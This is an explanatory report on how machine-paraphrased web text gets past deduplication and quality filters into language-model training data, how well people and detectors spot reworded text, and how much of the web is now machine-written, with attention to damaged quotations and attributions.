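# Machine-paraphrased web text and what language models learn about quotations and sources

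## How reworded articles reach a language model

Article spinning is the use of software to reword an existing text, usually by replacing individual words with synonyms, so that it passes as new. Website owners have done this since the mid-2000s, mostly to other people's articles and mostly to draw visitors from search engines. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also reword texts, and they do it in fluent prose. The term "machine paraphrase" covers both methods.

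Developers of language models collect billions of web pages and train a model to predict the text on them, so a page with a garbled quotation can become training material. Whether the garbled version then appears in the model's answers depends on the steps between collecting the page and generating an answer.

### From synonym lists to language models

The simplest spinner needs only a list of synonyms. In an example from *Article Spinning*, a history on the plagiarism and copyright website Plagiarism Today, "The man ate a hamburger" becomes "The gentleman chewed a sandwich", which changes the meaning slightly. A text with twenty replaceable words and three options for each has about 3.5 billion possible versions.

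*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) examines the workings of The Best Spinner, a $77 program that spammers' forums treated as the standard tool. The program first turns an article into a template in a format called spintax, where curly braces hold each word and its alternatives, as in {Home|House|Residence|Household}. It then picks one option from each pair of braces. The options come from a dictionary that held 750,114 synonyms in August 2013. Users choose how often the program replaces a word. The manual advised replacing at least one word in four, on the grounds that plagiarism checkers such as Copyscape compare runs of four or more words because shorter runs produce too many false alarms. The software is therefore designed mainly to break up runs of words, with readability secondary.

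Search engines rank a page partly by how many other pages link to it, so some spammers reworded articles to create links. A spammer would take an article, often on an unrelated subject, spin it hundreds of times and post the versions on open wikis and article directories, each with a link to the site being promoted. Zhang and colleagues found one advertisement offering 500 spun and posted articles for $5. Other site owners want readers, who bring advertising money, and they reword articles to hide the copying.

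Article spinning did best between 2005 and 2010. On February 23, 2011, Google released a ranking update that affected 12% of all search results. The update hit spinning very hard, according to Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning* (2018). Spinning made a modest comeback around 2020, before language models arrived.

404 Media's *We Need Your Email Address* describes how the site's four journalists noticed in December 2023 that bots were scraping their articles, running them through a spinner and republishing them. Their interview with a man about his unfortunate surname appeared on two sites, with a headline about the name's "benefits" on one and its "advantages" on the other. One tool they tried, SpinRewriter, makes 1,000 versions of an article per click. Another, Byword, used OpenAI's GPT-4 and had customers paste in the addresses of competitors' articles. In June 2024,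 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for a site that used ChatGPT to copy other outlets' technology news with no human involvement. It published 53 articles in one day. The reporter who commissioned it found them well written and, as far as he could tell, accurate, which suggests that a fluent rewrite need not garble the original.

Google's rules now cover both generations of tools. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a ban on "scaled content abuse", which means mass-producing unoriginal pages, by people or machines, to manipulate search rankings. Google's help page, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, lists "synonymizing" and translating scraped text among the examples.

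The business continued after the ban. In September 2026, Dupré and Christian (2026) described in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* a company that buys struggling news sites and fills them using AI, fake writers and plagiarism. The company said it had 50 million page views a month. Two weeks later, Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that it had stopped publishing, at least for a while, after their investigation. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, put the number of AI-generated news sites in French above 15,000.

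### From web page to training text

Pages like these enter a model's training data through a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves what it finds. The developer then throws most of it away. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains unusually full figures for this. The company started with 245 billion raw pages, from commercial suppliers and from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. Leaving aside the non-English pages, which went through a separate process, the later steps look like this, in trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one):

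| Stage | All non-foreign web text | General English pages only |
|---|---|---|
| After removal of exact copies | 111.0 | 100.8 |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 52.7 | 47.0 |
| After simple rules, such as document length | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| After a trained quality classifier | 9.7 | 6.7 |

About one in fifteen tokens of general English web text passed the filters. Other developers often apply the simple rules earlier but use much the same steps.

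The quality classifier is the step most likely to catch a spun page. Reflection AI had a strong language model judge whether each of several hundred thousand documents was worth keeping, then trained a small classifier on those judgments. The classifier should give clumsy synonym-swapped prose a low score. It probably would not do the same for a smooth rewrite with one wrong name, because it scores each page without comparing it to the original. If so, quality filtering works better against older spinners than newer ones.

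What remains goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−log p(next token | the tokens before it).

Training treats whichever token comes next on the page as the right answer. If a spun page has the wrong surname after a first name, training on it makes that surname more probable in that context. Beam's developers also restrict each prediction to text from the same document, so no single prediction draws on both a spun article and its original, even if both are in the data. A page that scores well is used more than once, and Beam's training went through its English web text about one and a half times on average.

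### Why spun copies survive near-duplicate removal

Removing exact copies does nothing about spinning, because one changed word makes a different document. Near-duplicate removal looks more promising, and it did delete half of Reflection AI's tokens. The standard method has the name MinHash. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, explain it in the course of describing a system that the AI company Zyphra has run on more than 30 billion documents. The software cuts every document into short overlapping sequences. The similarity of documents A and B is then the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together:

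J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Billions of documents are too many to compare pair by pair, so the software condenses each one into a list of numbers, in which similar documents tend to have the same number in the same place. It splits the list into B bands of R numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if they match on at least one whole band. For two documents with similarity J, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − J^R)^B, which stays near zero when similarity is low and rises steeply around a chosen threshold.

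A common choice is sequences of five tokens and a threshold of 0.8, as in *DataComp-LM* (2024) and *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026).

Replacing every fifth word of a 100-word text (words 5, 10, and so on) leaves 80 words unchanged, and anyone who put the two texts side by side would see the copying at once. But each of the text's 96 sequences of five consecutive words contains a replaced word, so none matches the original. The similarity is therefore zero, the same as for two texts with nothing in common.

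Far fewer changes are enough. A single replaced word spoils the five sequences that contain it, so k well-spaced replacements leave 96 − 5k sequences in common out of 96 + 5k. The settings in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), with 450 bands of 20 numbers, catch 99.4% of pairs at similarity 0.8 and 76% at 0.75. The same formula gives the last column here:

| Words replaced, out of 100 | Similarity | Chance of removal |
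|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1% |
| 20 (every fifth) | 0 | 0% |

The formula above is a simplification, since real systems count tokens rather than words and real spinners do not space their changes evenly. Zhang and colleagues measured what The Best Spinner did to a 482-word article on mobile advertising. At the gentlest setting (one word in four, with up to three synonyms), 84% of the words overlapped with the original, but the similarity on four-word sequences was only about 50%. That similarity ranged from 21% to 61% across all the settings they tried. Even 61% would give a removal chance of about 2% in the formula.

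Some developers add a second check. Reflection AI compares candidate pairs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. This would show that 80 of the 100 words in the example are unchanged, but the check runs only on pairs that MinHash has already flagged. With sequences of five tokens or more, MinHash would almost never flag the spun copy.

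Near-duplicate removal can tilt the balance towards altered text. A correct news agency story on 200 newspaper sites shrinks to one copy, while 200 spun versions of it can stay 200 documents if they pass the quality filter. When the rule does catch a lightly altered copy, it may delete the original instead. Within a batch, Zyphra's system keeps whichever document comes first in file order, and Reflection AI ranks by source priority and document quality, but neither method tests which text is the original.

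Research from 2026 suggests that deduplication misses paraphrased text in general. Deduplicated web corpora still contain "paraphrased templates" and pages that repeat each other's content, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for programming problems equivalent to those in two well-known tests. Standard filters, MinHash together with matching of 13-token sequences, removed 0.09% of the pairs they found for one test and none for the other. These were coding exercises, often written independently, so the figure does not carry over to news articles, but the filters can miss reworded articles too because they compare wording rather than meaning.

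Software can also compare documents by meaning. It turns each document into a vector of numbers and deletes those whose vectors lie close together. *DecomposeRL* (2026) includes such a step because MinHash misses paraphrased pairs, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025) uses one on a corpus of about 4.5 million documents on manufacturing. The computation required is one obstacle to doing this for the whole web. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to compute vectors for 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The method may also delete honest news reports, since two reports of the same speech are close in meaning.

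Surviving copies leave traces in a model. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) placed artificial 100-token sequences in books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a small language model on the books. They then tested how well the model's predictions separated those sequences from others it had not trained on, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90. When the copies differed from the reference sequence in four tokens each, the score was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Slightly different versions of a text therefore reinforce one another. However, the experiment measured memory for the wording as a whole and did not test which variant a model would produce where the versions differ, which in a quotation may be at the speaker's name.

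### What a quotation has to preserve

A quotation is right only if the words are the ones the person used, the speaker is the person who used them, and the source is where they appeared. Here is an example in which the sentence, the speaker, the organisation and the newspaper are all made up:

> "We cannot promise a safe crossing before spring," Helen Marsh of the River Trust told the *Harbour Courier*.

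A synonym spinner might turn it into this:

> "We cannot guarantee a secure junction before spring," Helen Swamp of the Stream Confidence told the *Harbour Messenger*.

This is an altered quotation because the words inside the quotation marks have changed, and their meaning has changed too, from a ferry crossing to a road junction. "Helen Swamp" and "the Stream Confidence" are corrupted names that no longer identify the right person or organization. If a real Helen Swamp exists, the sentence is also a misattribution, because it credits her with words she never said. A reader who wants to check the interview will look in the wrong newspaper.

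Rewording software can change names like Marsh and Trust because they are also ordinary words. The Best Spinner leaves alone any word missing from its dictionary, so an unusual surname would normally stay unchanged. But Zhang and colleagues found that such words made up only about 6% of the average document.

A language model is unlikely to turn Marsh into Swamp. The greater risk is that it rewords the quoted sentence but keeps the quotation marks, or drops the reference to the *Courier*. The site that 404 Media paid for published an uncredited rewrite of one of 404 Media's own stories. Even where the quoted words are unchanged, the result is a secondhand quotation, which comes from a text other than the original speech, interview or publication, and the reader can no longer trace it to that original.

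### The four steps

A damaged quotation can get from a reworded page into a chatbot's answer only if four things are true. They need different kinds of evidence, and strong evidence for one does not make up for a gap in another.

1. **Reworded text is common in what models train on.** A count of spun pages on the open web is only a start, since filters may delete most of them.
2. **Rewording damages quotations and names.** Checking this takes originals and copies side by side. Awkward prose elsewhere on the page proves little, because a spinner can mangle an article and still leave its quotations alone.
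3. **Models learn the damage.** The correct version is often in the training data too, perhaps many times over, and a model could simply learn that one.
4. **Models repeat it without warning.** A model that has learned a wrong attribution might still flag it, by telling the user that the quotation is unconfirmed, disputed or wrong.

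## Detection experiments: can people and software spot reworded text?

Counting the reworded pages in a crawl requires a way to recognize them. A detector's sensitivity is the share of reworded texts it catches, and its specificity is the share of human texts it correctly passes. A detector with a specificity of 95% therefore has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

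Detection scores near 100% are common in this research, but many hold for only one rewording tool, usually an old one.

### Matching copies by the words a spinner leaves alone

Because The Best Spinner leaves alone any word missing from its dictionary, Zhang and colleagues extracted the dictionary from the program and built a detector, DSpin, around the missing words. DSpin compares two pages like this:

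1. It splits each page into words that are in the dictionary and words that are not.
2. It applies the similarity formula from near-duplicate removal to the words outside the dictionary, counting single words instead of sequences.
3. If the result is at least 75%, it compares the dictionary words as well. A word counts as a match if the other page has the same word, a synonym, or a synonym of a synonym. The pair has to reach 70%.

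For the article about mobile advertising, comparing words outside the dictionary gave similarities of 75% to 98%, while comparing four-word sequences had never given more than 61%. Unrelated articles scored 28%. Step 3 is included because pages have so few words outside the dictionary that some foreign text or a few symbols could make two unrelated pages match.

Zhang and colleagues then spun 30 articles 20 times each, changing about one word in three, and DSpin matched all 600 copies to the right source. They used the same dictionary for spinning and detection, which made the test easier than detecting spun text in practice. They also inspected 198 matched pairs of real pages from spam-filled wikis and an article directory, and found no pair of unrelated texts. With that sample size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Of the 72 wiki pairs, 27 were mostly identical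 text, with differences such as an added title or footer. Because they inspected only matched pairs, they couldn't tell how many spun pages DSpin missed.

The method needs at least two versions of a text and the spinner's dictionary, and a language model has no such dictionary to extract.

### Judging a paragraph without its original

In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to decide from a single paragraph whether software had reworded it. The training data came from 4,012 Wikipedia articles with the site's "featured" quality label. It included about 98,000 original paragraphs and 102,000 reworded with a tool called SpinBot. The researchers tested the classifiers on paragraphs from Wikipedia, research papers, and theses by students with English as a second language.

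Some of the test paragraphs came from another spinner, SpinnerChief, which was absent from the training data. Its default setting is meant to change every fourth word, but it changed about 13% of the words. A higher setting, meant to change every second word, changed about 19%.

These are the scores on Wikipedia paragraphs, as the percentage of paragraphs classified correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

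| Classifier | SpinBot | SpinnerChief, default | SpinnerChief, higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using word vectors | 89.6 | 60.3 | 66.8 |
| BERT | 99.9 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
| Longformer | 99.9 | 63.0 | 67.1 |

BERT and Longformer are very small language models by today's standards. BERT went from almost perfect to worse than chance when the spinner changed, so it had probably learned SpinBot's particular substitutions rather than anything general about spinning. Longformer did better on the other texts, scoring 76% on research papers and 70% on theses at SpinnerChief's default setting, still far below 99.9%.

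Light spinning was the hardest to classify. In one thesis, SpinnerChief turned "using internal resources" into "making use of internal resources", which a person could easily have written. Plagiarism checkers have more trouble with heavy spinning, because they look for matching text and heavy spinning leaves less of it. Turnitin, the market leader, reported a 75% match with known sources for Wikipedia text at SpinnerChief's default setting, 50% at the higher setting and 30% for SpinBot. A checker and a classifier together should therefore catch more than either alone, provided the checker has the source in its index.

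People were not very good at spotting reworded text either. In an earlier survey by Tomáš Foltýnek and colleagues, 73 participants judged SpinBot excerpts and were right 78.4% of the time. Wahle and colleagues tested 32 people from the academic integrity community on SpinnerChief excerpts, and their accuracy averaged 65.6%. Six of the ten excerpts were spun, so answering "spun" every time would have scored 60%. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 100%, and some participants said that oddities such as lowercase acronyms had helped them. Unlike ordinary readers, they also knew they were looking for spun text.

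### Finding tortured phrases and undoing them

Spun text is easier to spot in technical writing. When a spinner replaces the words in a fixed scientific term, the result is called a "tortured phrase", such as "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues collected about 3,000 of these phrases with the help of other researchers. The Problematic Paper Screener website searches the literature for known examples and had flagged 11,945 papers by October 2023, according to *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024).

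A list of tortured phrases can only find phrases already on it. To find new ones, Martel and colleagues used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Their software hides one word of a sentence, and SciBERT gives a probability to every word that could fill the gap. The software flags the hidden word if its probability is low or if many other words rank above it. Checking words one at a time worked badly, because only about a third of the flagged words belonged to a tortured phrase.

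The results improved when a single suspicious word was enough to flag the whole noun phrase around it. The method then found 87% of the tortured phrases (its recall), and 61% of its flags were correct (its precision). It caught "width and profundity" because of the word "profundity" alone. It missed "convoluted neural system", a spun version of "convolutional neural network", and wrongly flagged "brain tumor". Martel and colleagues conclude that experts still have to check the results. The test sentences came from a collection with a lot of spun text, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary papers.

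*Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (Maiti, Panth and Satapathy, December 2025) describes a program for recovering the original term behind a reworded phrase. The program also uses SciBERT to find unlikely phrases. It then searches a collection of papers for the document closest in meaning, picks the best-matching sentence and compares the unlikely phrase with every run of one to five words in that sentence. If nothing is similar enough, it gives no answer. It correctly turned "malignant growth cell lines" back into "cancer cell lines".

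The program restored 23.67% of the terms across 300 test pairs, even though each test included the right source document. SciBERT, without a source, restored none. The 23.67% may be too high, because Maiti and colleagues describe changing "synthetic cognition" back to "intelligence demonstrated" as a success, although "intelligence demonstrated" isn't a technical term.

A current language model would probably recognize "colossal data" as "big data" without any source, since the field has one accepted term. Names are harder to recover because "Helen Swamp" could have been Helen Marsh, Fenn or Moore in the original.

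### When GPT-3 does the rewording

Language models rarely produce phrases like "flag to clamor". In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) had two models, T5 and GPT-3, reword papers, theses and Wikipedia articles after seeing examples of human paraphrases. Fifty people recruited online then judged texts one at a time. They were right 82% of the time for text reworded by SpinnerChief, 56% for T5 and 53% for GPT-3, barely better than guessing.

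Five plagiarism researchers and raters with a university degree gave the original Wikipedia texts 3.98 out of 5 for clarity, GPT-3's paraphrases 3.92 and SpinnerChief's 2.52.

The 82% for SpinnerChief is far above the 65.6% for the same tool in the other experiment. The two experiments used different participants and excerpts, and the one that found 82% did not count "I don't know" answers. Neither figure should be taken as the general rate at which people notice spun text.

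Software had little more success with GPT-3's paraphrases. Longformer scored between 51% and 55% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while random guessing scored about 50%. The best detector was GPT-3 itself, which scored 64% to 67% with only a few examples and no special training for the task.

The lead author's dissertation, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025), reports that models trained on different types of paraphrase reached 89.6% accuracy on Wikipedia and 66.5% on research papers, ahead of people in both cases. These look like the same results as two scores in the studies above, 89.55% (for word vectors on SpinBot text) and 66.52% (for GPT-3), so they are probably not evidence that detection has improved since.

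### Text reworded by current models

All of those scores are now out of date. Copied articles today are more likely to be a person's text rewritten by a newer language model, and this combination is unusually hard for software to detect.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small open models reword 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and write new texts on the same topics. With every detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of the new texts but only 31% of the reworded ones. Binoculars, which also works from word probabilities, caught 94% of the new texts and 15% of the reworded ones. A detector's advertised detection rate for "AI-generated text" can therefore be several times higher than its rate for reworded articles.

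*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, November 2026) reports the newest test, which used much newer models and included 38 passages of recent US government prose reworded by GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen rewrite gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 means guessing. The detector Binoculars scored 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.39. Both usually rated the rewrite as more human than the human-written original, and Wang and colleagues do not know why.

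Jev, a general-purpose model that was simply asked who had produced the text, scored 0.94 on the full set of 92 passages, which also includes rewrites by older models. At its default cutoff it caught 91% of the rewrites but also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. The test covers a single genre, and the prompts asked for stereotypical AI prose with sentences that start with "Additionally" and "Furthermore", so the results could be quite different for rewritten news.

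Commercial detectors mislabel human writing as AI-generated far less often. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested one of them, Pangram, which wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. The number of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten them.

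New models can also make a detector's score obsolete within months. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the detector Pangram 4 detected only 11% of mathematical proofs written by GPT-6 Astra. The study's own detector detected 27%, and 65% after retraining on a small amount of text from the newest models. These proofs were newly written, but detectors for reworded articles presumably need the same retraining.

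*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the best closed models, used as detectors, now match purpose-trained detectors and almost never flag human text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), two versions of the EditLens detector distinguished AI-edited text from human text with 88% and 93% accuracy, compared with 70% for a classifier based on writing style.

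The disagreement is partly about what to count. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, and the benchmarks in the frontier-model study use a different cutoff. Under a threshold like Pangram's, an article could count as human if software changed only one quotation.

### How many flags are right

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time if reworded pages are rare. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and someone runs it on 10,000 pages:

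| | Half the pages are spun | 2% of the pages are spun |
|---|---|---|
| Spun pages | 5,000 | 200 |
| Spun pages flagged (90%) | 4,500 | 180 |
| Human pages | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Human pages flagged (5%) | 250 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 27% |

The detector is the same in both columns. What changes is the number of human pages that it can get wrong. In general, if p is the share of pages that are spun, the share of flags that are right is

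sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Both situations are realistic. Zhang and colleagues classed about half of the pages they analyzed from abused wikis as spun, but only 7% of those from the article directory. If 7% of pages were spun, the detector in the example would be right about 58% of the time.

When 2% of pages are spun, it flags 670 pages, or 6.7% of the total, so reporting the flagged share as the amount of spun text would more than triple the true figure. Jev's default cutoff, with 91% sensitivity and 24% false positives, would do much worse, and only about 7% of its flags would be right.

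A detector with a very low false-positive rate can be right about most of the pages it flags, even when few pages are reworded. If Pangram wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 human pages and catches only half of the reworded ones, about 98% of its flags are still right when 2% of pages are reworded. Its false-positive rate on web pages may be just as low, since *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 control pages. But missing half of the reworded pages leads to an underestimate of how common they are, about 1% when the true share is 2%.

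### A reworded page can quote correctly

None of these detectors checks whether a quotation is accurate. In a sample that Wahle and colleagues printed, GPT-3 reworded two sentences about a charity tennis match but kept the names of Bill Gates and Roger Federer, the date and the arena. Flagging this text as machine-paraphrased would be correct, even though all of those details are accurate.

In a test separate from detection, Wang and colleagues checked what survives rewording. Their software lists the numbers, the names of people and organizations, and the quoted passages in an original, then looks for each in the rewrite. Quoted passages must match word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

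The first test used the output of 11 commercial rewriting tools. The source texts contained 15 quoted passages, and no tool kept more than four intact. However, only six of the 15 were statements by named people. Most of the others were sample phrases, such as lines to use when asking for a promotion, and rewording those does no harm.

The results for an open rewriting model are more relevant to news. It rewrote AI-styled versions of the government texts, which contained 18 quoted passages, 13 of them statements by named people. The model's instructions were to leave quotations unchanged, but its four released versions each reworded 12 to 14 of the 18, while losing only one to four of 378 names. The sample is small, and even "didn't" for "did not" counts as a change. A count of reworded pages would not show that the model altered most of the quotations but kept almost every name.

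Even a perfect detector of machine paraphrasing will pass a page where a person typed out a quotation and credited it to the wrong speaker, because no software reworded the text.

*MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that estimates AI editing word by word. It could show that software had probably changed something inside the quotation marks, but not what the speaker had said. That takes the original or, failing that, another copy. DSpin's old method of pairing up copies is useful here, because if two copies word the same quotation differently, at least one is wrong.

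## Samples of the web: how much text is machine-made

In August 2026, about a quarter of web pages with more than a few lines of text contained writing that a language model had generated or edited, according to the largest count so far. Other counts range from 7% to 35%, mainly because some cover every page while others cover only new pages, whole sites or newspapers. None of these counts measures how much of the text rewords somebody else's article.

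### Five million pages

For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October 2026, Visokay, Pan and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), a condition that 58% of the pages in the archive met. The crawler doesn't reach most social media or anything behind a login, so those pages are missing from the sample.

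A plain random sample would contain very few pages from well-known sites. The researchers therefore sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which is high when many important sites link to a domain. From each snapshot they took 20,000 domains, including every domain in the top tier, and picked random pages from each. They then weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the crawl.

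Their estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with large differences between groups:

| Pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the best-linked domains | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked domains | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com domains | 29.5% |
| On .org domains | 14.6% |
| On .edu domains | 6.1% |
| On .gov domains | 5.8% |
| With 300 words or more | 30.2% |
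| With fewer than 150 words | 15.2% |

The top tier consists of about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the bottom tier includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. National news outlets, which publish many of the quotations that other sites copy, are in the middle tiers. The machine-made share was 13.2% in the second tier from the top. The two lowest tiers hold 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase in machine-made text since December 2021. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

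### Correcting for the detectors' mistakes

Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram, a freely available relative of the commercial Pangram detector, on every page, and Binoculars on the pages with any English. If p is the true share of machine-made pages, then for either detector

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the denominator of the earlier formula for the share of flags that are right. Solving for p gives

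true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 27% of pages. The true share is then 0.22 / 0.85, or about 26%, so missed pages and false alarms nearly cancel out. False alarms outnumber missed pages when machine-made pages are rare. In the earlier example, where only 2% of pages were spun, the same detector flagged 6.7%, which the formula corrects to 2%.

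The estimate depends on the accuracy of the error rates. If the specificity in the first example is actually 90%, a flag rate of 27% implies that the true share of machine-made text is 21%. If the specificity is 95% but the sensitivity is 70%, the true share is 34%.

Before 2022, the web held so little text from language models that nearly every flag had to be a mistake, so the researchers used the 30 snapshots from those years to estimate specificity. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones in these snapshots, apparently because it reacts to the templates of some sites.

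Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody knows which recent pages are machine-made. The estimate had to come from collections of labeled texts, where Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI-generated texts in a large English collection and 36% of the non-English ones in another. Unlike the simpler formula, the published model estimates the error rates and the true shares together, for every combination of language, length, domain ending and link tier, and accounts for their uncertainty in the result.

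The estimate's 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty because the model assumes that each detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and have stayed the same since. Variants that kept this assumption but let the share of AI text change over time gave 22.3% to 24.2%. A variant with no change in the error rates gave 27.7% but fit the data much worse. When the researchers let specificity drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. More AI text and a less accurate detector can both increase the number of flags, and the crawl alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

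The second detector, Binoculars, also adds very little, so the headline figure depends mostly on one detector. In the calibration for the early snapshots, the formula's denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was between −0.06 and 0.04 for Binoculars, where zero means no better than chance. In the most recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

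### Why other counts differ

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots.

Part of the gap comes from which pages and what text each study counted. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages if they had counted every page and left in the menus and footers. They say this range brackets Bestvater and colleagues' 10%, but the whole range is above 10%. A stricter cutoff may explain some of the remaining gap, since Bestvater and colleagues' method flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Their 10% is also the share of pages flagged, with no correction for detection errors. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity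 of 72%, the formula raises it to about 13%. A stricter cutoff would probably miss more machine-made pages, which would raise the corrected figure further.

The Pew Research Center, which published the study, checked Open Pangram against the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of them, but because most pages are human-written, two detectors can agree that often and still disagree about many of the pages they flag. The reported kappa of 0.61, a measure of agreement beyond chance, implies that each detector left unflagged, on average, more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

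Signs of AI are much more common on new pages than on the web as a whole, which still contains decades of human writing. Bestvater and colleagues found them on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at roughly 35%, for websites newly published in mid-2025. They used 33 monthly samples of English-language sites from the Internet Archive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on Pangram's detectors and they cover different periods. The first covers pages from nearly four years, while the second covers only the newest sites at a date more than a year before the first count.

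*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimates the share of websites that are machine-dominated, meaning that a language model wrote most or all of their informational prose with little human input. The system scores 15 pages per site with the detector Binoculars and feeds the spread of scores to a simple classifier, so that a few wrong scores don't decide the outcome. In tests, it mislabeled 0.12% of human-written sites. It classed 7.3% of 117,069 sites from 2020 to 2026 as machine-dominated. The share was 2.0% among sites that Common Crawl first archived in late 2022. It rose to 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% among those from early 2026.

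The fall probably reflects newer models that are harder to detect rather than fewer machine-made sites. He and Govindan built test sites with models from 2026, and the system detected none of the sites made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds. The commercial Pangram detector recognized new sites that Binoculars missed, but it would have cost over 300 times as much.

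Some of these sites make it hard to know who wrote or published a text. One group of 18 sites that shared an advertising account had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all of its articles to one invented author. The address CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

Newspapers have a lower rate than new websites. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labeled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

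| Count | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of text, all languages, August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
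| He and Govindan | Machine-dominated sites among all sampled, 2020–2026 | 7.3% |
| He and Govindan | Machine-dominated sites among those first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles in American newspapers, summer 2025 | 9.1% |

### Machine-made text and reworded text

A page that detectors flag as machine-made may be an essay a model wrote from a one-line prompt, a shop owner's own text polished by a model, or a model's rewrite of another site's news story. Only the rewrite is the kind of machine paraphrase that can damage someone else's quotations, and the detectors can't distinguish it from the other two.

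The count by He and Govindan deliberately leaves out most rewrites. Their test data included 328 sites for which they had asked a language model to rewrite human-written pages. The system is supposed to class such sites as not machine-dominated, and in each trial it did so for all but one to three of them. A site that runs other people's articles through a chatbot would therefore probably not be included in the 20.9%.

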